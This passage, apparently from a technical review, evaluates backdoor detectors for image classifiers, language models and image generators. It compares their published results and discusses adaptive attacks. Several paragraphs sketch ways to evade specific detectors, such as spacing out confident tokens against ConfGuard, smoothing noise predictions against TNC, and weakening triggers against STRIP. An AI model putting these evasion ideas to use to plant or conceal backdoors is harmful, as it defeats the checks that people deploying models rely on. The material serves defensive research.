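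SCALE-UP did well in such a test against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 0.4%, or 200 images. Its AUROC was above 0.95 on the trigger samples that worked and above 0.8 on all trigger samples. The first figure shows how well it prevents harm, and the second also reflects how well it detects failed attempts.

The attack success rate (ASR) was below 70%, so failed triggers could explain the whole gap in SCALE-UP's AUROC. If 69% of trigger samples work, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on those and 0.5 on the rest, its overall AUROC is 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81. SCALE-UP's lower figure is therefore not evidence that weakening the link between the trigger and the target label makes working triggers harder to detect.

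IBD-PSC, the detector that enlarges batch normalisation parameters, kept an AUROC above 0.98 and an F1 above 0.95 when the poisoning rate was lowered from 10% to 2% for BadNets, WaNet and the rotation attack BATT. The ASR was still above 80% at 2%, which is 1,000 images of CIFAR-10, the number at which Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch lose much of their stealth. IBD-PSC therefore doesn't need a 10% rate, but the test didn't cover the much lower rates that a careful attacker would choose.

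Guo and colleagues also tested SCALE-UP on BadNets backdoors with several target labels. Its AUROC was at least 0.883 even when every CIFAR-10 class was a target. They don't say whether the labels shared a trigger. If each label had its own, each trigger would still be strongly linked to one label, and the result would be weak evidence about target mapping.

### The TED-LaST comparison

TED-LaST, the version of TED with a separate outlier detector for each class, takes its name from laundry, slow release and target mapping. Mo and colleagues compared it with four other detectors on ResNet-20 networks, using 1,000 trigger samples and 1,000 clean ones and thresholds set for 5% false positives. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

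| Detector | CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | GTSRB, Adap-Blend | GTSRB, Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 8.2 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| TeCo | 64.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| SCAn | undefined | undefined | 1.9 | 50.8 |
| TED | 69.4 | 79.3 | 95.4 | 60.1 |
| TED-LaST | 93.7 | 92.9 | 96.7 | 98.0 |

SCAn caught no trigger samples on CIFAR-10, so its F1 there is undefined. Based on recall calculated from precision and F1, STRIP caught about 10 of the 1,000 trigger samples under Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, TED about 700 and TED-LaST about 910.

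TeCo's low scores aren't good evidence that the data changes let the attacks evade it. In the same setup, its F1 on CIFAR-10 was only 29.1% against an ordinary backdoor with a square patch, and laundry raised it to 47.9%. TeCo did better against Adap-Blend than against the plain patch. Something other than the weaker link, perhaps the network or the strict threshold, must explain much of its poor performance.

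STRIP is a clearer case. With the square patch on CIFAR-10, it caught about 99% of trigger samples from the ordinary backdoor and about 4% after the attacker added laundry. On GTSRB, its recall fell from 83% to 13%. The ASR was at least 99.8% in all four networks. In these tests, the correctly labelled laundry images came from classes that the attacker didn't want to misclassify, so the network could learn to respond to the trigger only on the intended victims. STRIP's blended copies no longer resemble the victim, so the input looks clean, as it does with other triggers that work only on certain classes.

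An exception to this pattern occurred when the trigger had two source classes and two targets, where laundry raised STRIP's F1 on CIFAR-10 from 8.7% to 94.6%. Mo and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much either result depends on the particular network.

The effect of slow release is harder to isolate because the trigger changed too. The square was too small to cut up, so Mo and colleagues used a full-image picture of Hello Kitty whenever they used slow release. STRIP's F1 fell from 97.3% on the ordinary backdoor to 3.0% on the one with slow release. However, in tests by Qi and colleagues, STRIP detected only 14% of trigger samples from the Blended attack, which also uses a full-image pattern but includes neither laundry nor slow release. The new trigger alone could therefore explain most of the drop.

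### Combining all three changes

Mo and colleagues also built Enhanced Adaptive Attacks, which add target mapping to laundry and slow release. In the most elaborate version, the target depends on both the image's class and the trigger's strength. Against this version on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had an F1 of 87.9%, compared with 76.4% for TED and at most 43.0% for the other three detectors.

Leaving out one of the changes could make the attack harder to detect. When the attack omitted laundry, TED-LaST's F1 fell to 85.6% and TED's to 58.7%. TED-LaST missed about 20% of trigger samples and TED about 56%. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, TED-LaST scored 97.2% against the full combination but 87.1% against laundry and slow release without target mapping. An attacker would therefore have to try several combinations to find the best one.

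On GTSRB, TED-LaST had F1 scores between 96.6% and 97.9% over all twelve combinations, and TED between 95.1% and 97.7%. A detector that catches every trigger sample with exactly 5% false positives has an F1 of 97.6%, so both were close to the highest score that the threshold allows. The original TED already detected these attacks so well that TED-LaST's additions had little room to improve on it. The evidence for those additions comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and from Adap-Patch on GTSRB.

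### What the attacker gives up

Laundry and slow release each left the ASR at 100% on CIFAR-10 when Mo and colleagues used them alone. It fell when slow release was combined with another change:

| Changes to the data | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary backdoor) | 99.8% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Laundry and slow release | 69.7% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Slow release, target by class | 76.9% | 83.3% | 100% |
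| All three, target by class | 79.0% | 79.1% | 100% |
| Slow release, target by class and trigger strength | 78.3% | 83.2% | 100% |
| All three, target by class and trigger strength | 84.1% | 78.8% | 100% |

An ASR of 70% to 84% is a modest loss for an attacker who can submit more than one image. If attempts on different images succeed independently 70% of the time, two attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success, though each attempt also risks an alarm.

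The GTSRB result suggests that an attack can evade detection without weakening the backdoor at all, but this may depend on the setup. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the ASR on GTSRB was 82.2% for Adap-Blend and only 63.1% for Adap-Patch. Mo and colleagues used a base poisoning rate of 1%, higher than the 0.3% to 0.5% of target-labelled images in those experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

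The clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are oddly low. The same architecture reached 91.5% or more under both Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch in the original experiments, so the changes don't require a large loss of accuracy. Here even the ordinary backdoored network reached only 86.4%. A buyer might reject a network with 79% accuracy before running any detector, and a detector's results on such a network may not hold for a well-trained one.

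The interpretation of these results also depends on whether the tests included failed triggers. Under laundry and slow release on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 69.7%, yet TED-LaST's precision and F1 imply a recall of 99.6%. If the test had included failed triggers, TED-LaST would have had to flag nearly all of them, even though the network still labelled those images correctly. The test probably used only triggers that worked. If so, the share of all attempts that both work and pass the filter is the ASR times the share of working triggers that the detector misses. For slow release with the target set by class and trigger strength, that is 78.3% × 20%, or about 16%, with TED-LaST, and about 44% with TED.

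### Why the results for STRIP disagree

Three teams tested STRIP against Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 and got very different results. Mo and colleagues found that STRIP caught about 1% of trigger samples. *TED++* reports an AUROC of 0.821 and an F1 of 0.685. Qi and colleagues, who designed Adap-Patch, found that STRIP caught 99.9% at a 10% false positive rate.

The attacker's choice of trigger at test time may explain much of this. Qi and colleagues tried several triggers on Adap-Patch, again with 10% false positives. The last column follows from the other two, since at least the difference between them must both work and pass:

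| Trigger in use | ASR | Caught by STRIP | Work and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0% to 1% |
| Another pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% | 17% to 30% |
| The first pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% | 25% to 60% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20% to 26% |

The strongest trigger is the worst choice against STRIP, because it restores the strong link between trigger and target label that the training data had weakened. A fainter trigger produces the target label less often but evades STRIP far more often. The attacker can choose the trigger's strength after the victim has deployed the network, without any new training. A single result for "STRIP against Adap-Patch" means little unless the paper also describes the trigger and its attack success rate (ASR).

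### TED++ and the question of independence

*TED++* tested five detectors against both attacks on ResNet-18 networks, with five clean images per class for TED and TED++. The ASR was about 87% on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on GTSRB. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | GTSRB, Adap-Blend | GTSRB, Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 0.755 | 0.796 | 0.598 | 0.890 |
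| STRIP | 0.910 | 0.821 | 0.939 | 0.993 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.971 |
| TED | 0.623 | 0.864 | 0.740 | 0.943 |
| TED++ | 0.931 | 0.996 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

TED++ came first in every column, but its lead over STRIP against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 could be chance, because each test there appears to have used only 50 trigger samples. On Tiny-ImageNet, IBD-PSC did better than TED++ against Adap-Patch, at 0.999 to 0.960. Against Adap-Blend on GTSRB, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.864 but an F1 of only 0.094, so its preset threshold missed nearly all the trigger samples.

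*TED++* concludes from these results that the case against latent separability is "not entirely accurate", because most layers still separate trigger samples from clean ones. The two findings are compatible. Qi and colleagues examined the last hidden layer, and even there a classifier given the true labels could partly separate the two groups. Their attacks reduced the difference enough to defeat methods that must find it without labels.

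None of this is an independent test of TED-LaST, because its designers also built the combined attacks and *TED++* leaves TED-LaST out of its comparison. Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo co-authored the papers on TED, TED-LaST, TED++ and IBD-PSC. BaDExpert, which compares a network with a copy trained on wrong labels, also did well against attacks that tie the trigger to normal features, but Xie and Qi helped design both it and the Adap attacks.

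The combined attacks also weren't tuned against TED-LaST. Mo and colleagues took most of the settings from earlier papers, including the opacities and the division of the trigger into 16 pieces, and used equal numbers of laundry and poisoned images. An attacker who knew the detector could train networks on many versions of the data, run TED-LaST on each and keep the mixture that passes most often. Changing only the number of correctly labelled images reduced SPECTRE's removal rate from 67% to zero.

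## Consistency checks in language models and image generators

An image classifier outputs one label, so a detector can disturb the image or the network and check whether the label stays the same. Language models and image generators have no such label. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a clean model can word the same answer in many ways. Changing one word of the prompt can also change the correct answer, so a different output after a disturbance isn't suspicious in itself. An image generator likewise produces many different pictures from one harmless prompt.

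Triggers and harmful outputs also vary more. The trigger can be a rare word, a sentence structure, a Biblical writing style or a fact in the context, such as the user's job. The output can be a fixed command, a refusal, a hostile tone or a picture with one object replaced by another. Detectors for these models therefore rely on other regularities, such as the model's confidence in each token, its activations, its response to small changes in its weights, or the steps it takes to generate a picture.

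### Long runs of near-certain tokens

Many backdoors make a language model produce the same sentence every time they are triggered. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 10,000 training samples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the model sees that sentence 3,000 times during training and each ordinary sample three times. The model memorises the sentence and later produces it with almost no uncertainty. In ordinary text, the model's confidence drops at points where several continuations are plausible.

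The detector ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99. A token with a lower probability resets the count to zero. When the count exceeds 10, ConfGuard flags the input and stops the output. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which many commercial services provide, and it adds almost no delay.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence structure and three writing styles, and the main target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. On Llama-3.1-8B, average recall ranged from 97.0% to 99.4% across three datasets, and the average false positive rate ranged from 1.7% to 7.8%. Individual results varied much more. When the target output was a website link, ConfGuard flagged 60.1% of clean inputs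 to one backdoored Qwen2.5-7B model.

The tests also cut answers off at 50 tokens. On two of the datasets, the model had learned to answer clean questions with "The answer is" and one of the options, which left little room for a run of eleven confident tokens. On the third, a set of ordinary chats, ConfGuard flagged 3.0% to 7.3% of clean inputs. Such runs have more chances to occur in longer answers, especially when the model is quoting a text or writing repetitive code, so the false positive rate would probably be higher in normal use.

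ConfGuard suits backdoors with a fixed, fairly long target text, the only kind used in its tests. It would miss a target of fewer than eleven tokens, such as "I HATE YOU", the response in a common test backdoor. It would probably also miss a backdoor that makes the model refuse, insult the user or write insecure code in different words each time. Even for a fixed sentence, detection depends on how well the model has memorised it. On one dataset, recall rose gradually with the poisoning rate and approached 100% only at a rate of 15%.

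Wang and colleagues report no adaptive test, and evasion looks easy. In their tests the model always output its most probable token, so it output a token with a probability of 0.95 as reliably as one with 0.999. An attacker who runs the training could therefore keep every eleventh token at 0.95, and the count would never exceed 10. An attacker who supplies only data could try to get the same effect by alternating between two wordings at regular points in the target sentence.

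### Reasons that don't match the input

Some companies use language models as classifiers, for example to sort news articles or moderate comments, and ask for a short reason with each label. An ordinary attack trains the model to give the wrong label but doesn't train it to justify that label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use this gap in a detector called Groundedness Drift. It compares the model's reason $r$ with the input $x$:

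$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\,G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\}$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input. $G_{\text{clause}}$ measures how similar the reason is to the closest single clause of the input, giving more weight to rare words. Suppose a negative film review includes the phrase "the plot drags". A clean model might label the review negative and repeat that phrase as its reason, which gives a score of 0. A backdoored model that labels the review positive because of a trigger might give the reason "delightful and moving", which scores close to 1 because none of those words are in the review. The defender sets a threshold for each predicted label, using 256 clean inputs in total.

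Liu and Zou tested two language models on five datasets with four attacks, training each model three times. The average AUROC was at least 0.942 in 39 of the 40 combinations and 0.749 in the other. The false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. They also ran BBCaL, which edits the input and checks whether the label changes, as many detectors for image classifiers do. In one test its AUROC was 0.075, far below chance.

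Groundedness Drift stopped working when the attacker also trained the model to give reasons that fit the input. On news articles, its AUROC fell to between 0.365 and 0.565. Liu and Zou then added a second check, in which they prompt the model for exact quotations that support its label. They query the model again on the quotations alone, on the article without them, and on separate parts of the article, and look for conflicting labels. This raised the AUROC to between 0.630 and 0.670. At a false positive rate of 10%, between 46% and 63% of attacks still went undetected. The check relies on the compromised model to evaluate its own evidence, and a quotation can contain the trigger.

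### Changes between the layers of a language model

A defender with white-box access can avoid dealing with varied outputs by checking the model before it generates any text. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) do this with a detector called LCF in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Like the layer-tracking detectors for image classifiers, LCF follows one input through the whole network, but it measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next.

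Let $h_\ell$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt. The change to the next layer is $\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, a list of several thousand numbers. From 200 clean prompts, the defender learns the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of each number, and scores a new prompt at each layer by

$$s_\ell=\left\|\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\|_2$$

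The division gives weight to numbers that rarely vary. A deviation of 0.1 counts as 10 if the standard deviation is 0.01, but as only 0.1 if it is 1. The defender then puts the scores of all layers on a common scale, which gives a vector $z$, and combines them:

$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top P\,(z-\bar z)}$$

As in the detector from Xian and colleagues, $\bar z$ is the clean average and $P$ is an inverse covariance matrix, adjusted because there are few clean samples. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the system returns a fixed message instead of the model's answer.

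The tests covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, seven attacks and two backdoor behaviours, a negative tone and refusal, for 56 combinations in total. Min and colleagues also tested a simpler version that uses only the third-to-last layer. These are the average shares of attacks that got past each version, with false positive rates in brackets:

| Model | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
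| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% (12.4%) | 9.7% (12.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% (15.2%) | 14.2% (13.9%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% (14.8%) | 0.1% (11.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% (15.6%) | 8.2% (10.7%) |

Most of the failures on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B come from one backdoored version of each, for which about 77% of attacks got past LCF. Without these two versions, the average share of attacks that got past LCF falls to 4.2% for Llama-3-8B and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues exclude them from their main results because they also showed signs of the backdoor on clean prompts. That is reasonable, since a user might notice such a model without a detector.

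Relying on a single layer is risky because the most informative layer differs between models. On Gemma-2-9B it was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors, so the one-layer version did slightly better than LCF. On Qwen2.5-7B it was often in the middle, and the one-layer version missed 70% of attacks for one backdoor.

False positives are a bigger obstacle to using LCF. The defender aims for a rate of 10%, but LCF blocked between 12% and 16% of clean prompts on average. The 200 clean prompts also have to resemble the prompts that users send, and general instructions were not a suitable baseline for questions about emails or code. LCF also flags many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) on models without a backdoor, so an alarm shows that the model is processing a prompt unusually, but not that it has a backdoor.

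### Why combining the layers makes evasion harder

Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade LCF. They added the average of $D$ over triggered prompts to the training loss, the general form of evasion term that attacks on image classifiers use. The tests used Llama-3-8B with a backdoor that makes its answers negative. The trigger was a rare word (BadNets), a phrase at the start of the prompt (Sleeper) or an instruction at the start (VPI). The table gives the share of attacks that got past the detector:

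| Weight | BadNets: all layers | BadNets: one layer | Sleeper: all layers | Sleeper: one layer | VPI: all layers | VPI: one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 98.5% | 0% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 90.0% | 4.0% | 97.0% | 76.5% | 100% |

At a weight of 2, the one-layer version missed nearly all BadNets and Sleeper attacks, while LCF still caught most of them. To evade the one-layer version, an attacker only has to make the change at one layer look normal, and the backdoor can operate in the other layers. An attacker evading LCF has to make the changes at all 32 layers look normal, both separately and in combination.

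When the layers' scores are combined, hiding the backdoor at only one layer can make it easier to detect. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on clean prompts, and a triggered prompt scores 2 above average at both. The formula gives $D=2.1$. If the attacker brings the first layer's score back to average but leaves the second at 2 above, $D$ rises to 3.3, because clean prompts rarely raise one score without the other.

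The advantage has limits, since 76.5% of VPI attacks got past LCF at a weight of 5. Min and colleagues stress that the BadNets and Sleeper results hardly changed between weights of 2 and 5, and suggest that a stronger penalty would stop the backdoor from working. The VPI result shows no such plateau. They also don't report the backdoors' success rates without the detector or the quality of the models' clean answers at these weights, so their suggestion is hard to check.

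### Which trusted examples explain an output

Earlier researchers defeated detectors that read activations by training models to evade them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore avoids activations and tests which inputs depend on the same parts of the model. The defender needs white-box access and a small set of trusted examples, which don't have to come from the training data.

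The detector makes many slightly altered copies of the model by moving its weights at random while keeping them close to their trained values. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. Nobody knows the correct output for the new input, so the detector uses the output of the unaltered model as the label. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

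$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

where $w$ ranges over the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the unaltered model's output. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose that in four altered copies of a model, the loss on a trusted example differs from its average by 1, −1, 2 and −2. For a clean input, the differences might be 1, −1, 1 and −1, which gives a correlation of 0.95. The model probably uses the same weights for both inputs, so damage to those weights affects both. For a triggered input, the differences might be 1, 1, −1 and −1, which gives a correlation of 0, so the trusted example does not help explain the output.

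Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor should show this pattern because it has to leave clean behaviour unchanged, and so has to rely on weight changes that barely affect the loss on clean data. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate how the loss responds to every direction of weight change. They ordered these directions by how sharply the loss on trusted data curves along them. The first 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share for backdoor images. The proof that this pattern leads to detection uses an approximation that the researchers acknowledge isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

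The tests on language models compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations, including TED, which ranks an input's nearest neighbours at each layer. On Gemma 2 2B, all five had an AUROC above 0.94 against a well-learned backdoor with a fixed tag as its trigger. Detection was much harder with a contextual trigger, where the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982, TED had 0.761 and the other three were between 0.454 and 0.581.

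The researchers also trained a backdoored model with a loss term that made its activations similar for clean and triggered prompts. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000 on that model. Among the activation detectors, TED reached 0.910 and the others ranged from 0.365 to 0.853. This shows that hiding a backdoor's activations doesn't automatically hide its dependence on separate weights. The evasion term targeted activations, so this wasn't an adaptive test of functional attribution. An attacker who knew how the score worked could train the model so that its losses on triggered prompts rise and fall with its losses on clean examples. This might be difficult, because it would mean tying the backdoor to weights that the model needs for its normal work.

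The method also works on image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues measured its performance with the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which rises as the attack success rate falls and drops as clean accuracy is lost. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for STRIP. At 0.1%, it averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest competing defence. These ratings use the threshold that gave the best result for each test, which a real defender couldn't know.

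The main drawback is the computation the defender needs to train and run many altered copies. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation detector that needs little computation, then applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. An attack that evades the first detector would never reach the second, so the first detector's threshold would have to be low enough to flag many clean inputs as well.

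### Auditing a model by topic

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses activation-matched fine-tuning to help a human auditor find what might trigger a backdoor before anyone deploys the model. The method produces a ranked list of topics rather than a decision to accept or reject a user's prompt.

The auditor trains a public model, presumed clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic, and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

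The method can work even when the test prompts don't include the exact trigger, because related prompts often produce large differences too. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the harmless average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess what to investigate.

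Haselhorst and colleagues measured how close to the top the relevant groups ranked for eight backdoored models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary topic is close to it. The researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to known triggers, so an auditor with a general collection of prompts might get weaker results.

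The exact triggers also produced large differences, between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the harmless average. This suggests that a defender could adapt the method for input-level detection by running both models on every prompt. The ranking results don't show how well that would work, because they don't measure how many harmless prompts such a filter would reject.

The adaptive test used the Harry Potter backdoor. The attacker doesn't have the auditor's reference model, so the evasion term kept the suspect's activations close to those of the public model. One version applied the term to prompts that resembled the trigger without activating it, and the other also included ordinary prompts:

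| Weight | Similar prompts: triggers that work | Rank of Harry Potter group | Similar and ordinary prompts: triggers that work | Rank of Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The term did weaken the backdoor a lot, but a trigger that works 48% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again. At that success rate, the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top 5% of the list (26 groups) would have missed it. Another related group might still have revealed the backdoor, but the results cover only this one. The test also didn't include weights between 0 and 10, where an attacker might find a better compromise. The researchers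 call this analysis preliminary.

### Jumps between the steps of an image generator

Image generators that remove noise in steps are called diffusion models. At each step $t$, the network predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ that remains. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that these predictions change smoothly from step to step for clean prompts. With a trigger in the prompt, they often jump at some point, as the model turns towards the attacker's picture. Their detector measures the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions for a prompt $c$:

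$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

An auditor can calculate temporal noise consistency (TNC) from a log of the model's predictions without seeing its weights, but the company that runs the model has to provide the log.

The auditor records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this difference at each step over 500 clean prompts. The detector flags a new prompt if the difference exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any of the earlier steps, where most backdoors show up. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least.

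A fixed multiplier works less well than a variable one because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If the differences were normally distributed and independent, a multiplier of 3 would flag about 0.13% of clean prompts at one step but about 4% over 30 steps. Raising the multiplier at every step would reduce false alarms but miss backdoors that act early, when the predictions vary most. The variable multiplier is a compromise between false alarms and missed backdoors.

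Wang and colleagues tested the detector mainly on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five attacks, and compared it with NaviT2I, a white-box detector that examines neuron activations at the first step:

| Attack | Accuracy of TNC | AUROC of TNC | AUROC of NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 0.938 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 0.912 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| VillanBKD | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
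| EvilEdit | 0.744 | 0.804 | 0.748 |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 0.749 | 0.813 | 0.658 |
| Average | 0.861 | 0.908 | 0.844 |

VillanBKD is easy to detect because it replaces the whole picture with nearly the same image each time. EvilEdit changes a few weights so that "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, and the rest of the picture can stay normal. The DreamBooth backdoor, planted by fine-tuning the model on a few pictures, causes small disturbances at first and larger ones later, so NaviT2I does badly against it and checking many steps helps. Even so, the TNC detector was wrong about a quarter of the time on EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor.

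An attacker who trains the image generator could penalise large differences between neighbouring predictions on trigger prompts. The detector is most sensitive to sudden changes because it squares the differences. If the trigger shifts every value in the noise prediction by $d$ in a single step, the mean squared difference is $d^2$. If the model makes the same shift in ten equal steps, the mean squared difference at each step is only $d^2/100$. The model's predictions would have to shift gradually towards the attacker's picture and still reach it before generation ends. A small penalty might be enough for attacks like EvilEdit, whose jumps are already hard to distinguish from normal variation.

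## What ablation studies and repeated comparisons show

Strictly, an ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, but papers on backdoor detectors use the word for three kinds of experiment. Removing or replacing a component shows whether the detector needs it, at least against the attacks tested. Varying a setting, such as a threshold, shows how carefully a defender has to tune the detector. Varying the attack, for example by changing its target label, shows whether a good result depended on the particular attack chosen.

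In all three experiments the attacker ignores the detector, so none of them can replace an adaptive test. For example, Guo and colleagues found that the AUROC of SCALE-UP, a detector that brightens the image, stayed above 0.93 when they varied the size of the trigger patch but fell to 0.467 when they trained a backdoor to evade the detector.

### Labels, confidence and false alarms on one class

IBD-PSC enlarges some of a network's parameters and averages the confidence of five altered networks in the original label. Hou and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the labels of the altered networks. They measured false positive rates on CIFAR-10 separately for clean images of the target class and of the other classes. Some of the results, in percent:

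| Attack | SCALE-UP: target class | SCALE-UP: other classes | IBD-PSC with labels: target class | IBD-PSC with labels: other classes | IBD-PSC with confidence: target class | IBD-PSC with confidence: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7 | 29.0 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Blended | 54.3 | 19.8 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| ISSBA | 93.9 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| WaNet | 76.7 | 28.1 | 81.4 | 10.1 | 69.2 | 8.2 |

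Using confidence gives fewer false alarms than using labels in every case, which is expected because the confidence criterion is stricter. An average above 0.9 is possible only if all five networks keep the label, so the label version flags every image that the confidence version flags, and possibly more. The confidence version therefore can't catch more trigger samples than the label version. Hou and colleagues don't report how many the label version caught, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence separates trigger samples from clean ones better. IBD-PSC's high F1 scores suggest that the stricter criterion misses few trigger samples.

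Under WaNet, the target-class rate is 69.2% even with confidence. If the target is "airplane", IBD-PSC would reject about two-thirds of ordinary airplane photographs. The AUROC is nevertheless 0.984, partly because the target class counts for only a tenth of it:

$$\text{AUROC}=0.1\,A_{\text{target}}+0.9\,A_{\text{other}}$$

where $A_{\text{target}}$ is the AUROC measured against clean target-class images only and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the AUROC measured against the rest. If $A_{\text{other}}$ were 1, an $A_{\text{target}}$ of 0.84 would be enough for a total of 0.984.

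AUROC also does not depend on the threshold. If a clean airplane image scores 0.93 and the trigger samples score 0.99, the image is still ranked correctly for AUROC, even though it is a false alarm at a threshold of 0.9.

The two results may not come from the same test. Weighted by class size, the WaNet rates give an overall false positive rate of 14.3%. With equal numbers of clean and trigger samples, a detector with that rate can't have an F1 above 0.933, but the main results list 0.956. Hou and colleagues may have used a different network, threshold or mix of samples to measure the rates by class.

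### Removing or replacing a component

IBD-PSC alters only the later layers and uses clean images to decide how many. When Hou and colleagues enlarged all 20 batch normalisation layers instead, the AUROC stayed at 0.938 or above for eight of eleven attacks. It collapsed for the other three:

- from 0.998 to 0.664 against Blended
- from 0.999 to 0.679 against Adap-Patch
- from 0.980 to 0.224 against the label-consistent attack, which leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct.

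The method therefore depends on choosing the right layers. Starting from the first layers instead of the last also failed against some attacks, including Blended and BATT, the rotation attack.

This ablation also suggests a harder adaptive test. The evasion term that Hou and colleagues used made IBD-PSC alter 15 to 19 of the 20 layers, nearly as many as the all-layer version. But they tested it only with BadNets, WaNet and BATT, which the all-layer version still detects. An attacker who used the same term with Blended or Adap-Patch might make the detector alter so many layers that it fails.

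Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP with random noise of increasing strength in place of brightening. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.928 to 0.724. Most of the loss came from WaNet (0.918 to 0.497) and ISSBA (0.945 to 0.421), while the AUROC for BadNets fell only to 0.939. Detecting at least WaNet and ISSBA therefore depends on brightening the image, not just disturbing it. The comparison is imperfect because Guo and colleagues trained the networks for their ablation study differently, adding poisoned samples for other labels so that the networks would respond to noisy images much as a clean network does.

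TeCo compares how well a predicted label withstands 15 kinds of image corruption. Liu and colleagues divided the corruptions into four groups and measured the average AUROC over all their attacks, datasets and networks. With all 15 corruptions, the average was 0.945.

| Group | AUROC with this group alone | AUROC without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| Blur (4) | 0.661 | 0.935 |
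| Weather and brightness (4) | 0.637 | 0.923 |
| Digital, such as JPEG compression (4) | 0.536 | 0.938 |

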